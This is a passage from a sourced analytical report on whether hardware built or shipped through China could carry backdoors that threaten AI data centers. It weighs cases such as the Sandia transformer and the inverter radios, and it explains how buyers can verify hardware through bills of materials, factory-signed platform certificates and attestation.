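That August, the Federal Highway Administration warned US transportation agencies about undocumented cellular radios in "certain foreign-manufactured power inverters" and battery management systems. This warning may not be an independent second source. According to TimesLIVE's *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025), the Department of Transportation said the advisory summarized public and unclassified reporting. The advisory didn't say which countries the products came from.

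The best counter-evidence comes from Department of Energy laboratories, which inspected about 30 Chinese-made inverters. pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) reports that the laboratories found two whose communications differed from the documentation, and judged both differences unintentional and harmless. The department explained that documentation often lists only the communication features that are enabled. For example, a manufacturer might build one circuit board for several markets and leave the radio unused in some.

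A random sample of 30 inverters would have missed every malicious radio about 4 percent of the time if one in ten inverters had contained one, and about 74 percent of the time if one in a hundred had. Like the audit of Supermicro's boards, the inspection is therefore stronger evidence against widespread tampering than against tampering with a few targeted units. The findings that pv magazine describes cover only inverters, so they don't settle the claim about batteries.

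In May 2025 the trade group Green Power Denmark said that imported energy equipment contained unexplained electronic components. In June it ruled out a link with the American reports and said the equipment did not belong to the solar sector, so the case had less to do with inverters than it first seemed.

There has been a similar dispute over port cranes. In 2024, two committees of the US House of Representatives reported finding cellular modems on cranes from ZPMC, a Chinese state-owned company that makes most of the large cranes at American ports. They said some of the modems were not in the purchase contracts. ZPMC denied that its cranes were a cybersecurity risk, and the ports' trade association said it knew of no security breach involving them. A modem that sends maintenance data to the manufacturer can also give an intruder a way in, so finding one doesn't show why somebody installed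 it.

Solar inverters could harm AI data centers mainly by disrupting the grid. Experts told Reuters that control of 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption in Europe. An industry group estimates that Chinese-made inverters serve more than 200 gigawatts of solar capacity there. UPSs and generators are meant to keep a data center running through such a disruption. A radio in the site's own UPS or batteries would be a more direct danger, but no public report describes one.

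In July 2026, the United States stopped authorizing new foreign-made inverters. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) cites the inverters' remote connections and dependence on foreign suppliers as reasons, but does not mention any implant.

### The transformer that went to Sandia

The most famous suspect transformer weighed 500,000 pounds (about 227 metric tons). JiangSu HuaPeng, a Chinese manufacturer, shipped it from Shanghai to Houston in August 2019. VICE's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing 250-Ton Chinese Power Transformer* reports that the Western Area Power Administration, a federal electricity agency, bought it for nearly $3 million and planned to use it in Colorado. The agency sent it to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico instead.

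The government has never published what Sandia found. Officials would not comment when the *Wall Street Journal* revealed the diversion in May 2020, according to a complaint to federal regulators by Mabee (2021), a campaigner for grid security. E&E News' *Trump's grid order blindsides electricity sector* cites sources who said the word "seized" didn't apply, since the buyer was itself part of the Department of Energy. Unnamed insiders told *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, that the report was one of many American moves against Chinese technology companies.

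The manufacturer's representative told E&E News that the transformer's electronic accessories came from American and British companies, as the buyer had requested. If so, anyone who wanted to control the transformer remotely would have had to alter those accessories or add to them. The factory could have done either, but dominance in making transformers doesn't by itself give China control of their electronics.

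Two people have claimed that investigators found a backdoor in a Chinese transformer. Joe Weiss, a consultant on industrial control systems, wrote in Control Global's *Installed Chinese-made transformers can impact the grid today* that China had put hardware backdoors into a transformer at an American utility, and that this led the government to intercept the next one. He said elsewhere that engineers had noticed the extra electronics during acceptance testing. Alrich (2020), a grid security consultant, replied that the Sandia transformer never reached the utility and that he had never heard of a "hardware backdoor". Alrich's point about delivery doesn't refute Weiss's account in *Control Global*, because that account involves two transformers. But Weiss has not publicly named the utility or shown the part.

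The other claim comes from Latham Saddler, a former director of intelligence programs at the National Security Council. Mabee's *Chinese Transformer Threat Now Confirmed* quotes a July 2021 interview in which Saddler said the laboratory had found hardware "that had the ability for somebody in China to switch it off." He may well have seen classified reports, but he was running for the Senate at the time and gave no details that anyone could check.

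A Department of Energy official has said that more than 200 Chinese transformers entered the US energy sector over about ten years. If Sandia had found a remote off switch, officials would probably have urgently tried to inspect or remove the others. No public order required that, though officials might have warned the owners privately. I think the claim that the Sandia transformer had a backdoor is unproven and shouldn't count as a known case.

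### The Gladstone report

In April 2025 Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security, published the redacted version of Harris and Harris's report. They had interviewed more than 100 specialists and, in November 2024, visited an AI data center with former special forces operators. Their best-known claim is that an attack costing about $20,000 could shut down a $2 billion data center for six months to a year.

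The claim combines two spoken estimates. One operator said that a strike on a key component "could be done" for under $20,000 if the attacker already had the necessary parts. When asked how long it would take to reopen, the site's security lead answered, "A year? Six months at least." Elsewhere Harris and Harris give the cost as $20,000 to $30,000. They redacted the method, the component and the rest of the security lead's answer.

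The passage is about physical security and describes a strike that destroys equipment. The published text doesn't mention tampering with the component before delivery, so it isn't evidence about supply chain attacks. It does support the broader point that one hard-to-replace component can keep a site closed for a long time. If $2 billion of equipment loses its value evenly over five years, six idle months would waste about $200 million. Harris and Harris add that simple, cheap additions could block the least expensive versions of the attack.

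In the TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, they also told Perrigo about an attempted attack on an unnamed component at a leading company's AI data center. They had heard about it from officials and data center operators, and said it would have shut the site down for months if it had succeeded. The article doesn't give the date, place, attacker or method, so it is unclear whether the attempt involved tampered equipment.

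In the Gladstone report's chapter on hardware supply chains, Harris and Harris write that "back-door electronics are known to have been installed in Chinese-made transformers." Their only source is *A Cyber Pearl Harbor*, a story from CBN, an American Christian broadcaster, which relies on Weiss. The version that Charisma News reposted quotes him and then immediately states that the United States has already discovered backdoor electronics in a Chinese-made transformer. The claim in the Gladstone report therefore adds nothing to what Weiss had already said. Harris and Harris also write, without giving a source, that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as backdoors.

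Elsewhere in the chapter, Harris and Harris say that screening wouldn't adequately stop some ways of sabotaging equipment in the supply chain, but they redacted the details. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defense is to control every component from the mine to its installation. No data center operator comes close to that, and Harris and Harris accept that perfect security is impossible. The redactions may well protect real methods, since the brothers say the unredacted version circulated in the White House. But readers of the public version can't check these claims and have to trust a firm that sells advice on the problem.

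### The transformers at Colossus

In late 2025, Popular Information republished an investigation by the newsletter Oligarch Watch that applied the claim about transformers to Colossus, the AI data center in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI trains its models. Customs records showed that an xAI affiliate had imported at least eight shipments of Chinese transformers since October 2024. The shipments weighed 2,218 metric tons in total, about ten times as much as the transformer that went to Sandia.

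The records are good evidence that xAI bought the transformers, but the article offers no evidence that anyone tampered with them. Its warning about the danger relies on the Gladstone report, the Sandia case, the Reuters story about inverters, and Anthropic's sentence about backdoors in energy components. xAI's only reply to The Daily Beast's request for comment was "Legacy Media Lies."

The shipments came in 1,069 packages averaging about 2 metric tons each. Some of the transformers could handle more than 10,000 kilovolt-amperes, roughly enough for 80 racks of 120 kilowatts, and a unit of that size weighs far more than 2 tons. Many of the packages must therefore have held smaller transformers or separate fittings, so the number of packages is weak evidence of how many transformers xAI bought.

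That number affects what a saboteur could achieve. If power reaches the racks through many separate transformers, losing one would shut down only part of the site, and perhaps none of it if the others can take over. Shutting down all of Colossus would then require disabling either many transformers at about the same time or a single piece of equipment that they all depend on.

For remote sabotage, a transformer's electronics matter more than the origin of its steel and copper. Neither article says who made the controllers on these transformers, whether they connect to a network or whether anyone outside xAI can reach them. A transformer with no remote connection could still contain a timer or a deliberate weakness, but nobody could switch it off from China on a chosen day. The same questions apply to the transformers xAI has bought from the South Korean company Hyosung Hico. Some data center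 operators now build their own substations, according to Bloomberg Government, so they have to ask these questions themselves instead of the local utility doing it.

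## Does it matter whether a component is made in China?

A component's origin matters because it affects who could have reached the component before delivery, but it is much weaker evidence about whether anyone altered it. IAPS calls components manufactured in China "especially risky" and adds that products made elsewhere may be susceptible too. There are good arguments for both claims, but they are general judgments and don't rest on a count of cases. The IAPS report drew on interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security.

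### What the Chinese state can demand

The usual legal argument starts from the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Under Article 7, every organization and citizen must support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and keep secret what they know about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. Anyone who obstructs them risks dismissal, up to 15 days' detention or, if the act is a crime, prosecution. China Justice Observer, a website that publishes Chinese laws in translation, still lists the law, as amended in 2018, as valid.

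Two less famous articles could also help someone tamper with exports. Article 18 lets the agencies ask customs and border officials for exemptions from inspection, and Article 25 provides compensation for people who lose property by helping the agencies.

None of these articles mentions backdoors. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organizations, and Article 27 lets anyone report or sue an agency that exceeds its powers. In 2019 Li Keqiang, then China's premier, said the government had not asked its companies to spy on other countries and never would.

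*China's Weaponization of Global Cyber Supply Chains*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further than the text of the law and argues that the state can compel technology companies to insert vulnerabilities or leave them in place. In *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, Tanner (2017) called the law's obligations "ill-defined and open-ended" and saw signs that the drafters were shifting them from defense to offense. A company can't easily refuse a request when the law is this vague and the courts answer to the ruling party. American companies also receive secret orders to help with surveillance, but they can challenge them before independent judges.

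Collins and Bronk (2025), in *AI Geoeconomics*, quote Simeon Gilding, who ran signals intelligence and offensive cyber missions at the Australian Signals Directorate. His team imagined having the power to direct a company that supplied 5G phone networks. They concluded that "we could be awesome, no one would know", and that they could plausibly deny it if anyone did. But a transceiver maker has much less access after the sale than a 5G supplier, which maintains a network for years and keeps sending it updates.

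A factory in China also gives the state a way to tamper with components without a legal order. An agent among the engineers or night-shift workers could alter firmware, and the company's managers might never find out. China's security services can recruit and pressure people far more easily at home than in Texas or Taiwan.

### Flaws that the government learns about first

Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report security flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within 48 hours of discovering them. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) explains that the rule covers flaws in the products a company makes and in those it uses. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2022) describes it as covering hardware as well as software. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, still gives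 a two-day deadline. The government therefore usually learns of a flaw before a patch exists, while every affected machine is still vulnerable.

MIIT shares the reports with the police ministry and with China's national computer emergency team, which runs its own database. Cary and Del Rosso say the organizations with access to that database include a known PLA contractor and a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Cary told The Record that it was as if the United States made everyone report flaws to its cybersecurity agency, CISA, and then told the CIA and NSA to help run the database.

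The Ministry of State Security also has its own database of flaws. Cary and Del Rosso count 151 cybersecurity companies that must submit flaws to it. These companies employ at least 1,190 researchers and submit at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso think the ministry almost certainly considers each flaw for offensive use.

The evidence that the 2021 rule has led to more attacks is weaker. Microsoft noticed Chinese groups using a larger number of previously unknown flaws in 2022 and called the rule a likely cause, but Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The commission states more firmly that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government.

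This risk depends little on where a component was made. An American server maker that does business in China also has to report flaws to Chinese regulators, and researchers apparently have to report flaws they find in other companies' products. In 2021 the regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division because it had not promptly told them about a serious flaw in Log4j, a free program that an American foundation maintains.

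People can easily mistake flaws for sabotage, as Huawei's case shows. CSIS cites a 2019 audit by the security company Finite State, which found many backdoor-like vulnerabilities in Huawei's firmware and none like them in Western competitors' products. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had studied Huawei's code for years, said in 2019 that it blamed poor engineering for the defects it had found and did not believe they came from Chinese state interference.

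### How much of the equipment is Chinese?

Chinese companies supply most of the world's optical transceivers. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*, cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that their share is nearly two thirds, with 27 percent from the largest, Zhongji Innolight. Another research firm, LightCounting, counts seven Chinese companies among the ten largest suppliers. Martindale (2026), in *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*, puts the Chinese share at 56 percent.

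The figures for power equipment are harder to compare. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid* (2026) gives a single range for several quite different products. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Power Surge* (2025) counts only American imports. The transformer counts come from a news summary, Ground News' *Report Finds US AI Data Centers Rely on Chinese Power Gear*, and are the least certain.

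| Equipment | Chinese share or quantity | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical transceivers | 56 percent to nearly two thirds | World market | Martindale; Stanciuc |
| Inverters, batteries and control systems for the grid | 70 to 90 percent | Production | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Grid batteries | Over half | US imports | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission |
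| Low-voltage transformers | Over half | US imports | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission |
| High-power transformers | Over 8,000 in 2025; under 1,500 in 2022 | Units that US utilities imported from China | Ground News |
| Electrical equipment in general | 60 percent | World manufacturing capacity | Ground News |

Industry estimates often put China's share of the world's printed circuit board production at more than half, but they include boards for toys and phones. There is no good public figure for China's share of the boards in AI servers.

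The trade war has pushed many server makers to move production out of China, but dependence on China is deeper for power equipment, according to Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report. Coalition for Prosperous America's *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* divides the $653 billion of data center equipment that the United States imported in 2025 into nearly $580 billion of computing hardware and more than $70 billion of power equipment. The coalition, which lobbies for American producers, also considers the power equipment more exposed.

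China's share is largest in equipment that is poorly suited to stealing model weights. Accelerators and BMCs are better suited, but TSMC makes most accelerators, and another Taiwanese company, Aspeed, designs most BMC chips. China's market share is therefore a stronger reason to worry about disruption than about theft. The main exception is any server board or firmware that still comes from a Chinese factory.

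### Why origin isn't decisive

Western agencies ran most of the best-documented operations, including the NSA's interceptions and Crypto AG. That partly reflects what has leaked, since no one has published the files of China's Ministry of State Security as Snowden did the NSA's. But these operations show that an attacker doesn't need the equipment to be made in its own country, because it can tamper with goods in transit wherever they were made.

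Tampering in transit can work on AI servers too. In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed people, that American authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of servers with advanced chips, to catch smugglers diverting them to China. Some of the trackers were reportedly inside the servers themselves. A tracker is much simpler than a backdoor, but hiding either one requires opening the shipment without the recipient noticing.

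"Made in China" is ambiguous. It can refer to the place of final assembly, the owner of the factory, the parts inside or the author of the firmware. CSIS warns that assembly in Vietnam, Malaysia or Mexico can "launder" the origin of Chinese components. A transceiver from a Chinese company may contain a signal processor from an American one, and Innolight, a Chinese transceiver maker, also has a factory in Thailand. Import rules differ on this too. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) explains that some US restrictions name particular companies, while others cover a whole class of foreign-made products.

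#### What exporters would lose

Chinese exporters have a strong commercial reason to keep their products free of tampering. *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off* (Li, 2026) describes suppliers trying to calm investors after news of a possible American ban. Nobody had presented an altered module. If somebody did, its manufacturer could lose most of its foreign customers, and Chinese competitors would probably lose many of theirs.

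But an intelligence service might value access to an AI cluster more than a company's sales, and the company might not know about the operation. Fear of losing exports would also be a weak deterrent in a war over Taiwan, when most of that trade would stop anyway. That fear is most likely to deter tampering with a whole product line in peacetime, and much less likely to deter altering a few units or adding a flaw that the company could pass off as a bug.

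### Remote intrusion is usually cheaper

Most of China's known successes came through networks. IAPS notes that state-sponsored Chinese groups have penetrated critical American networks and stayed undetected for months or years.

Volt Typhoon, which has targeted American infrastructure, hid its traffic behind hundreds of hijacked office routers. The US Justice Department said in January 2024 that most were Cisco and Netgear models too old to receive security updates. Both companies are American, so buyers who had avoided Chinese brands were no safer from this group unless they also replaced old equipment.

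Salt Typhoon, another Chinese state-sponsored group, broke into AT&T, Verizon and other phone companies and collected call records. In August 2025, agencies from the United States and a dozen other countries reported that such hackers were having considerable success with publicly known flaws. The agencies had not seen the hackers use previously unknown ones. Neither Volt Typhoon nor Salt Typhoon is known to have needed a tampered shipment. A remote attacker can also try thousands of targets and give up on those that are hard to break into, while an altered part may end up in the wrong building.

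Whether a component is made in China matters more once an AI company patches its equipment, removes the routes from the internet to its cluster and checks who logs in. For a company that hasn't done these things, it would make little sense to start by replacing Chinese transceivers.

### China's accusation against Nvidia

China has made the same kind of accusation about an American chip. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over "backdoor safety risks" in the H20. Nvidia designed this accelerator for the Chinese market, reducing its performance to comply with American export rules. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely.

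The regulator published no test results. Its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), mentions serious security problems in Nvidia's chips and gives two grounds for concern. American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and American experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. Neither of these shows that Nvidia had put such features in the H20.

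Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them." *Nvidia Denies Chinese Allegations of 'Kill Switches' in AI Chips* (Sun, 2025) reports a further denial the following week. Nvidia would have reason to deny a backdoor whether or not there was one, and customers can't examine billions of transistors. China also had a reason to make the accusation, since it wanted its companies to buy Chinese AI chips. China's claim is unsupported because there is no public technical evidence for it.

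American officials often reason about Chinese equipment in much the same way, treating it as suspect because a rival state has a motive to tamper with it and some power over the supplier. That is a sensible reason for both countries to take precautions, but it isn't evidence that either country's equipment contains a backdoor.

Trust is a bigger problem when rivals have to rely on the same machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a data center for checking whether countries are complying with an AI treaty. All sides would need confidence that no company in the chip supply chain, such as Nvidia, TSMC, Micron or Intel, had introduced a vulnerability. Open-source processors offer some precedent for this, but they are far slower than the best AI chips.

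The risk from a component's origin depends on the buyer. An American AI company has good reason to worry more about a Chinese supplier than an American one, because China has more to gain from stealing the company's model weights or stopping its work. A Chinese company has reason to worry more about the American supplier, and a Brazilian buyer might distrust both.

### What would moving production change?

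People arguing about Chinese components often treat three risks as one: the component may have a hidden function, a hostile state may be the first to learn about a flaw in it, or the supplier may stop deliveries. Moving production out of China would affect each risk differently.

| Risk | Would moving production help? | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden function | Yes, if the firmware and sensitive parts move as well as final assembly | Interdiction, recruited insiders and equipment already in use |
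| Flaw known first to China's government | Only a little while the maker still does business in China | Reports by Chinese customers and researchers |
| Withheld supply | Yes, more than it helps with the other two, but slowly | Dependence on Chinese materials |

How much moving production out of China protects against a hidden function depends on which steps move. If a company assembles Chinese circuit boards in Mexico, the country on the label changes, but the same people still install the firmware. Moving firmware writing and signing to a trusted country might help more than moving the soldering. CSIS also points out that older equipment stays in place after buyers change suppliers, so the risk would decline only as operators replaced it.

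When Chinese officials hear about a flaw first, patching it quickly helps more than moving production out of China. A company could avoid the reporting rule more fully by leaving the Chinese market, but few large manufacturers would give up those sales.

China has already used its control of supply as leverage. The commission's 2025 report says that Beijing began exploiting American dependence on its mineral refiners in July 2023, and treats this as a separate problem from cyberattacks through Chinese components. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, write that in early 2026 the Trump administration shelved a draft restriction on Chinese equipment for American data centers to avoid antagonizing Beijing after a dispute over rare earths. If so, China's control of rare earths has already helped protect its position as a supplier of data center equipment.

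New factories would weaken that leverage, but building them takes time. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear* names only two American makers of the transceivers that data centers need, Coherent and Lumentum, and says they lack the scale to replace Chinese imports. If Chinese companies have 66 percent of the market, as it reports, everyone else would have to nearly triple their output to replace that supply. New factories might still depend on China for materials. According to Quinn, Chinese companies rely on Western suppliers in the middle of the transceiver supply chain, but Chinese control of the basic materials at the bottom is entrenched.

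According to Perrigo, the Gladstone report predicts that delivery times for Chinese generators and transformers will "lengthen mysteriously" as China diverts them to its own sites. Deliberate delays could be hard to distinguish from an ordinary backlog, because the wait for large power transformers is already up to five years, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America.

IAPS recommends that governments first map which components come from China and then shift those supply chains to more trusted places. The map should also record what each component can reach. Server boards and BMC firmware should move first if the main fear is theft, but large transformers and transceivers matter more if it is a long shutdown, because they are hard to replace.

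### Data centers built abroad

While some equipment makers are leaving China, AI companies are building more of their data centers outside the West, partly because energy is short and permits are slow at home. IAPS expects these sites to be especially vulnerable. A server bound for one, even if it was assembled entirely in Texas, may pass through foreign ports, customs posts and warehouses, and the host country may have its own intelligence service or close ties to China's.

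Spare parts are a particular worry in colocation data centers, where several companies rent space in the same building. Shah and Feldman say these centers account for more than 90 percent of public data centers and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. Short-term local contractors often replace servers there, and one of them could install an altered part. Shah and Feldman argue that this takes far less effort than a complicated hack and is easier abroad, where oversight is weaker.

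That is plausible for someone who already has a badge, but they cite no case in which it happened. The largest training clusters also tend not to share buildings. The warning applies more to rented space where a company runs a finished model for local customers, since the weights may be just as valuable there as at home.

The local power supply may also be exposed. Collins and Bronk write that organizations linked to China could influence power grids and 147 power plants across Southeast Asia through ownership and other business ties. They don't report any tampering, but an owner could cut off a data center's power without touching the equipment on site.

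The closest known case to a data center attack of this kind was at the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia, which Chinese companies built. Collins and Bronk recount an investigation by the French newspaper *Le Monde*, which reported that technicians noticed in January 2017 that the servers were unusually busy between midnight and 2 a.m. Investigators found that the servers were sending large amounts of data to Shanghai every night. Inspectors later found microphones under desks and in the walls.

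China called the report absurd, and the head of the African Union's commission also rejected it. Even if the report is accurate, it doesn't show whether someone altered the servers before delivery or set up the transfers after installation. In either case, the builder's access to the site would have mattered at least as much as where the servers were made.

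## How can a buyer check where hardware came from?

A buyer can vet suppliers, ask for a list of parts, control the shipping, and compare each server with a certificate the manufacturer signed at the factory. The certificate is the best of these for catching a part swapped in transit. None reliably catches a manufacturer that tampers with its own products.

Organizations typically accept a delivered device as genuine without testing whether anyone has changed it, according to the NIST guide *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022).

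### Choosing the supplier

The simplest precaution is for a buyer to use only suppliers it has already vetted. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues recommend lists of approved bidders and manufacturers to keep out counterfeits. They also recommend that the buyer keep an inventory of its suppliers, rated by how critical their products are, and extend its security requirements to those suppliers' own suppliers. A review should consider who owns or influences each company and how well it checks its own suppliers.

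Vetting can show that a supplier is a real business with sensible procedures. Buying only from an approved list of suppliers would have protected the customers of Onur Aksoy, who sold counterfeit Cisco equipment through online storefronts. But vetting is unlikely to reveal that an intelligence service has recruited one of a supplier's engineers or secretly owns the company. Crypto AG, which was secretly owned by intelligence services, could have passed because it was an established Swiss company with a good reputation.

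The US government also accredits chip makers for sensitive work through its Trusted Foundry program. Thiergart and colleagues think the program could help with some components, but private companies can use it only when working for the government.

A good history with a reseller is weak protection. Diamond and colleagues give an invented example in which a company buys replacement servers from a reseller it has used before. The new servers run 25 percent slower than the old ones and contact network addresses in foreign countries where the company does no business. An investigation finds malware and counterfeit parts in the servers, and more counterfeit parts in the reseller's warehouse.

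### Hardware bills of materials

A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) lists the parts in a product, who made each one, and where. A task force of US officials and companies proposed a common format for these lists in CISA's *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023).

The lists are nested. A server's HBOM might list the main board as a single item, while a second HBOM lists everything on that board, including the BMC. The format has separate entries for the brand and the contract manufacturer. For a chip, it can also record the foundry and the plant that assembled and tested it. This makes "made in China" much less ambiguous, because the buyer can see which steps happened there.

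The buyer can also search the lists later. CISA points out that a supplier's promise that it complies with import restrictions is useful only for the date it was made, but an HBOM remains useful when the government restricts another company. A buyer could also search for a component with a newly discovered flaw, or for every product that depends on a factory that has closed.

CISA's framework for hardware bills of materials (HBOMs) is voluntary. An HBOM describes a product at the time of sale, so somebody has to update it after repairs or design changes. It can name the company that supplied a component's firmware, but the framework doesn't provide a way to examine where that firmware came from. This gap is serious because firmware is the easiest part of a server to alter.

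OODA Loop's *What Do You Know About HBOM* says these lists track the chain of custody. But CISA's fields cover makers, suppliers and factories, not the freight companies and warehouses that handle the finished product.

An HBOM is also only the vendor's account of what the hardware should contain. AMD says in *Why Device Provenance Matters* that it signs its HBOMs and provides traceable records from the design hand-off to the finished silicon. The signature lets a buyer confirm that nobody has changed the list since AMD signed it, but not that the list was complete or accurate. An accurate list is most useful when an inspector compares it with the board, because an implant would be a part that isn't on the list.

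### Custody, seals and hidden destinations

A custody record shows who held a shipment, when they received it and in what condition. NSA staff took intercepted equipment to a secret location before sending it on, and a detailed record might have shown an unexplained delay. But a delay can also mean that the freight company lost track of a pallet, and a record can't show what a warehouse worker did to a crate during a normal night shift. A small device inside the crate that logs location, movement and light can fill some of these gaps, unless the attacker finds and interferes with it.

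Tamper-evident packaging shows damage when somebody opens it. The manufacturer can number and photograph the seals, then send the pictures separately for the buyer to compare. But a team led by Roger Johnston at two US national laboratories, Los Alamos and later Argonne, studied more than 200 kinds of seal and found that people could defeat them quickly with simple tools. An intact seal is therefore only weak evidence that nobody touched the goods. A broken seal is a reason to inspect them, though customs officers also open crates for legitimate reasons.

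A buyer can also hide where the equipment is going. In 2015 Cisco's security chief, John Stewart, said the company shipped equipment for some worried customers to addresses with no connection to them. An agency that doesn't know which box is going to its target has to alter many boxes or give up. Stewart acknowledged that some risk remained.

Hiding the destination works best for small orders. Suppose an attacker has altered 10 of the 1,000 identical network devices in a warehouse. A buyer who takes 10 at random has about a 10 percent chance of getting at least one altered device, while a buyer who takes 500 has a 99.9 percent chance.

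An AI company that orders tens of thousands of accelerators can hardly stay anonymous, because very few companies place such orders. The integrator also has to know about the building's power and cooling, and export rules may require the seller to know who will use the chips. Using brokers to hide the buyer's identity adds more companies that handle the goods and could tamper with them. Buying anonymously is more practical for spare parts and for the small number of devices that encrypt traffic between sites.

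### A certificate from the factory

A buyer can use cryptographic checks without having to trust everyone who handled the shipment. These checks rely on digital signatures. The signer uses a secret private key to sign data, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one.

Most servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small chip that stores private keys and is designed never to release them. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM specification, also defines the platform certificate, a signed file that ties a list of a computer's parts to the particular TPM inside it.

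Diamond and colleagues tried out these certificates on laptops and servers from several manufacturers. For the Dell server, the process starts at the factory:

1. Dell builds the server to the customer's order and records its components.
2. The server's BMC creates a private key, which a root of trust in its hardware protects.
3. Dell signs a certificate that contains the list of components and the identities of the BMC and the TPM.
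4. Dell stores the certificate in the BMC and checks it before shipping the server.

When the server arrives, the buyer runs Dell's verification program, which doesn't need a network connection. The program first checks Dell's signature on the certificate. It then checks that the certificate used for signing traces back to Dell's root certificate, which is the basis for trusting all the others.

Next, the program checks that this BMC holds the private key that belongs to the certificate. A typical way to do this is to send a random number, n, for the BMC to sign:

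s = Sign(private key, n)

The program uses the public key to check that s is a valid signature on n. A different server with a copy of the certificate would fail this check, because the certificate doesn't include the private key. Replaying an old signature would also fail, because n is different each time.

If any of these checks fails, the program rejects the list of parts and stops. If they all pass, it takes an inventory of the server and compares it with the list.

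HPE's server in the project had a similar certificate. Intel instead let the buyer download the files from a website by entering the machine's serial number. ZPE Systems makes Nodegrid devices, which administrators use to manage other equipment remotely. Its *How to Validate the Platform Certificate* (2024) explains how customers can confirm that the certificate in a device's TPM came from ZPE.

The buyer also needs a genuine copy of the manufacturer's root certificate. An attacker who supplied both the server and the root certificate could sign a false list of parts, and the program would accept it. The buyer should therefore get the certificate directly from the manufacturer, not from a file or web link that came in the crate.

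### Following one server with a swapped drive

Suppose somebody in a warehouse opens a new Dell server and replaces one of its storage drives with one that contains malicious firmware. When the server reaches an AI company's receiving area, a technician connects it to an isolated network, as Diamond and colleagues recommend, and starts it from a trusted copy of an operating system on that network instead of from its own drives.

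The technician runs Dell's program. The signature is valid, and the BMC has the right private key, because neither the certificate nor the BMC has changed. The program then compares the parts and reports a mismatch, because the installed drive's serial number differs from the original's. A detailed log lists the expected and installed parts, so the technician knows which drive to remove.

A more careful attacker would program the replacement to report the original drive's serial number, which anyone holding the original can read. The comparison might then miss the swap. Dell's certificate lists cryptographic identities for the BMC and the TPM, but a part that only reports a serial number is much easier to imitate.

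A drive with its own private key can solve this problem. Diamond and colleagues connected three such drives, provided by Seagate, to the Intel server. The verification program sends the drive a challenge, and the drive signs it with its key. A replacement can copy the serial number but can't produce the signature without the original drive's key.

The attacker could also leave the original drive in place and change only its firmware. The drive would still have the right key and pass the identity check, so Seagate's drives also sign hashes of their firmware. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes. The buyer compares the signed hashes with those Seagate provides for the genuine firmware.

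| What the attacker does | Check that should catch it | Main weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Installs a drive with a different serial number | Comparison with the list of parts | Staff may dismiss the mismatch as a clerical error |
| Copies the original drive's serial number | The drive's signature | Many parts have no private key |
| Changes the original drive's firmware | Signed firmware hashes | The buyer needs the correct values; the part taking the measurements must be honest |
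| Changes the certificate to match the new drive | Dell's signature | The buyer needs a genuine root certificate |
| Replaces the BMC as well | The challenge to the BMC | The attacker may extract the original private key |
| Adds a part that never identifies itself | None of these | The buyer needs a physical inspection |

The project's evidence is weaker than this example might suggest, because Diamond and colleagues simulated the component swaps they describe. In one test they gave the software another machine's parts list, in a second they gave it the wrong certificate, and in a third they changed the virtual hardware of a simulated computer. The software detected the problem each time. They caution that the project was neither a comprehensive test nor a red-team exercise, in which testers act as skilled attackers. Their results show that the software can detect a mismatch, but not whether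 a state could get around it.

#### Repairs

After a technician replaces a faulty part, the server no longer matches its certificate. The Trusted Computing Group's standard therefore lets the owner issue a "delta" certificate that records the change. For Dell servers, Dell's technicians create a new list of parts and the company signs it.

Hardware fails every day in a large AI cluster, so replacements produce a steady stream of approved changes to the official parts list. An attacker who gets a malicious spare into the repair process could have its serial number added to that list. Spare parts therefore need the same checks as new servers before anyone signs the updated certificate.

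### Attestation

A platform certificate describes a server as it left the factory, while attestation lets the owner check what the server is running now. *Network Device Attestation Workflow* (2019), from the internet standards body IETF, describes attestation as a way to help protect the supply chain after manufacturing. An independent computer, called the verifier, obtains cryptographic proof of a device's identity and the state of its software.

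As the server starts, each piece of code computes the hash of the next piece before running it. The TPM combines these hashes into one value:

new value = Hash(old value, hash of the next piece of code)

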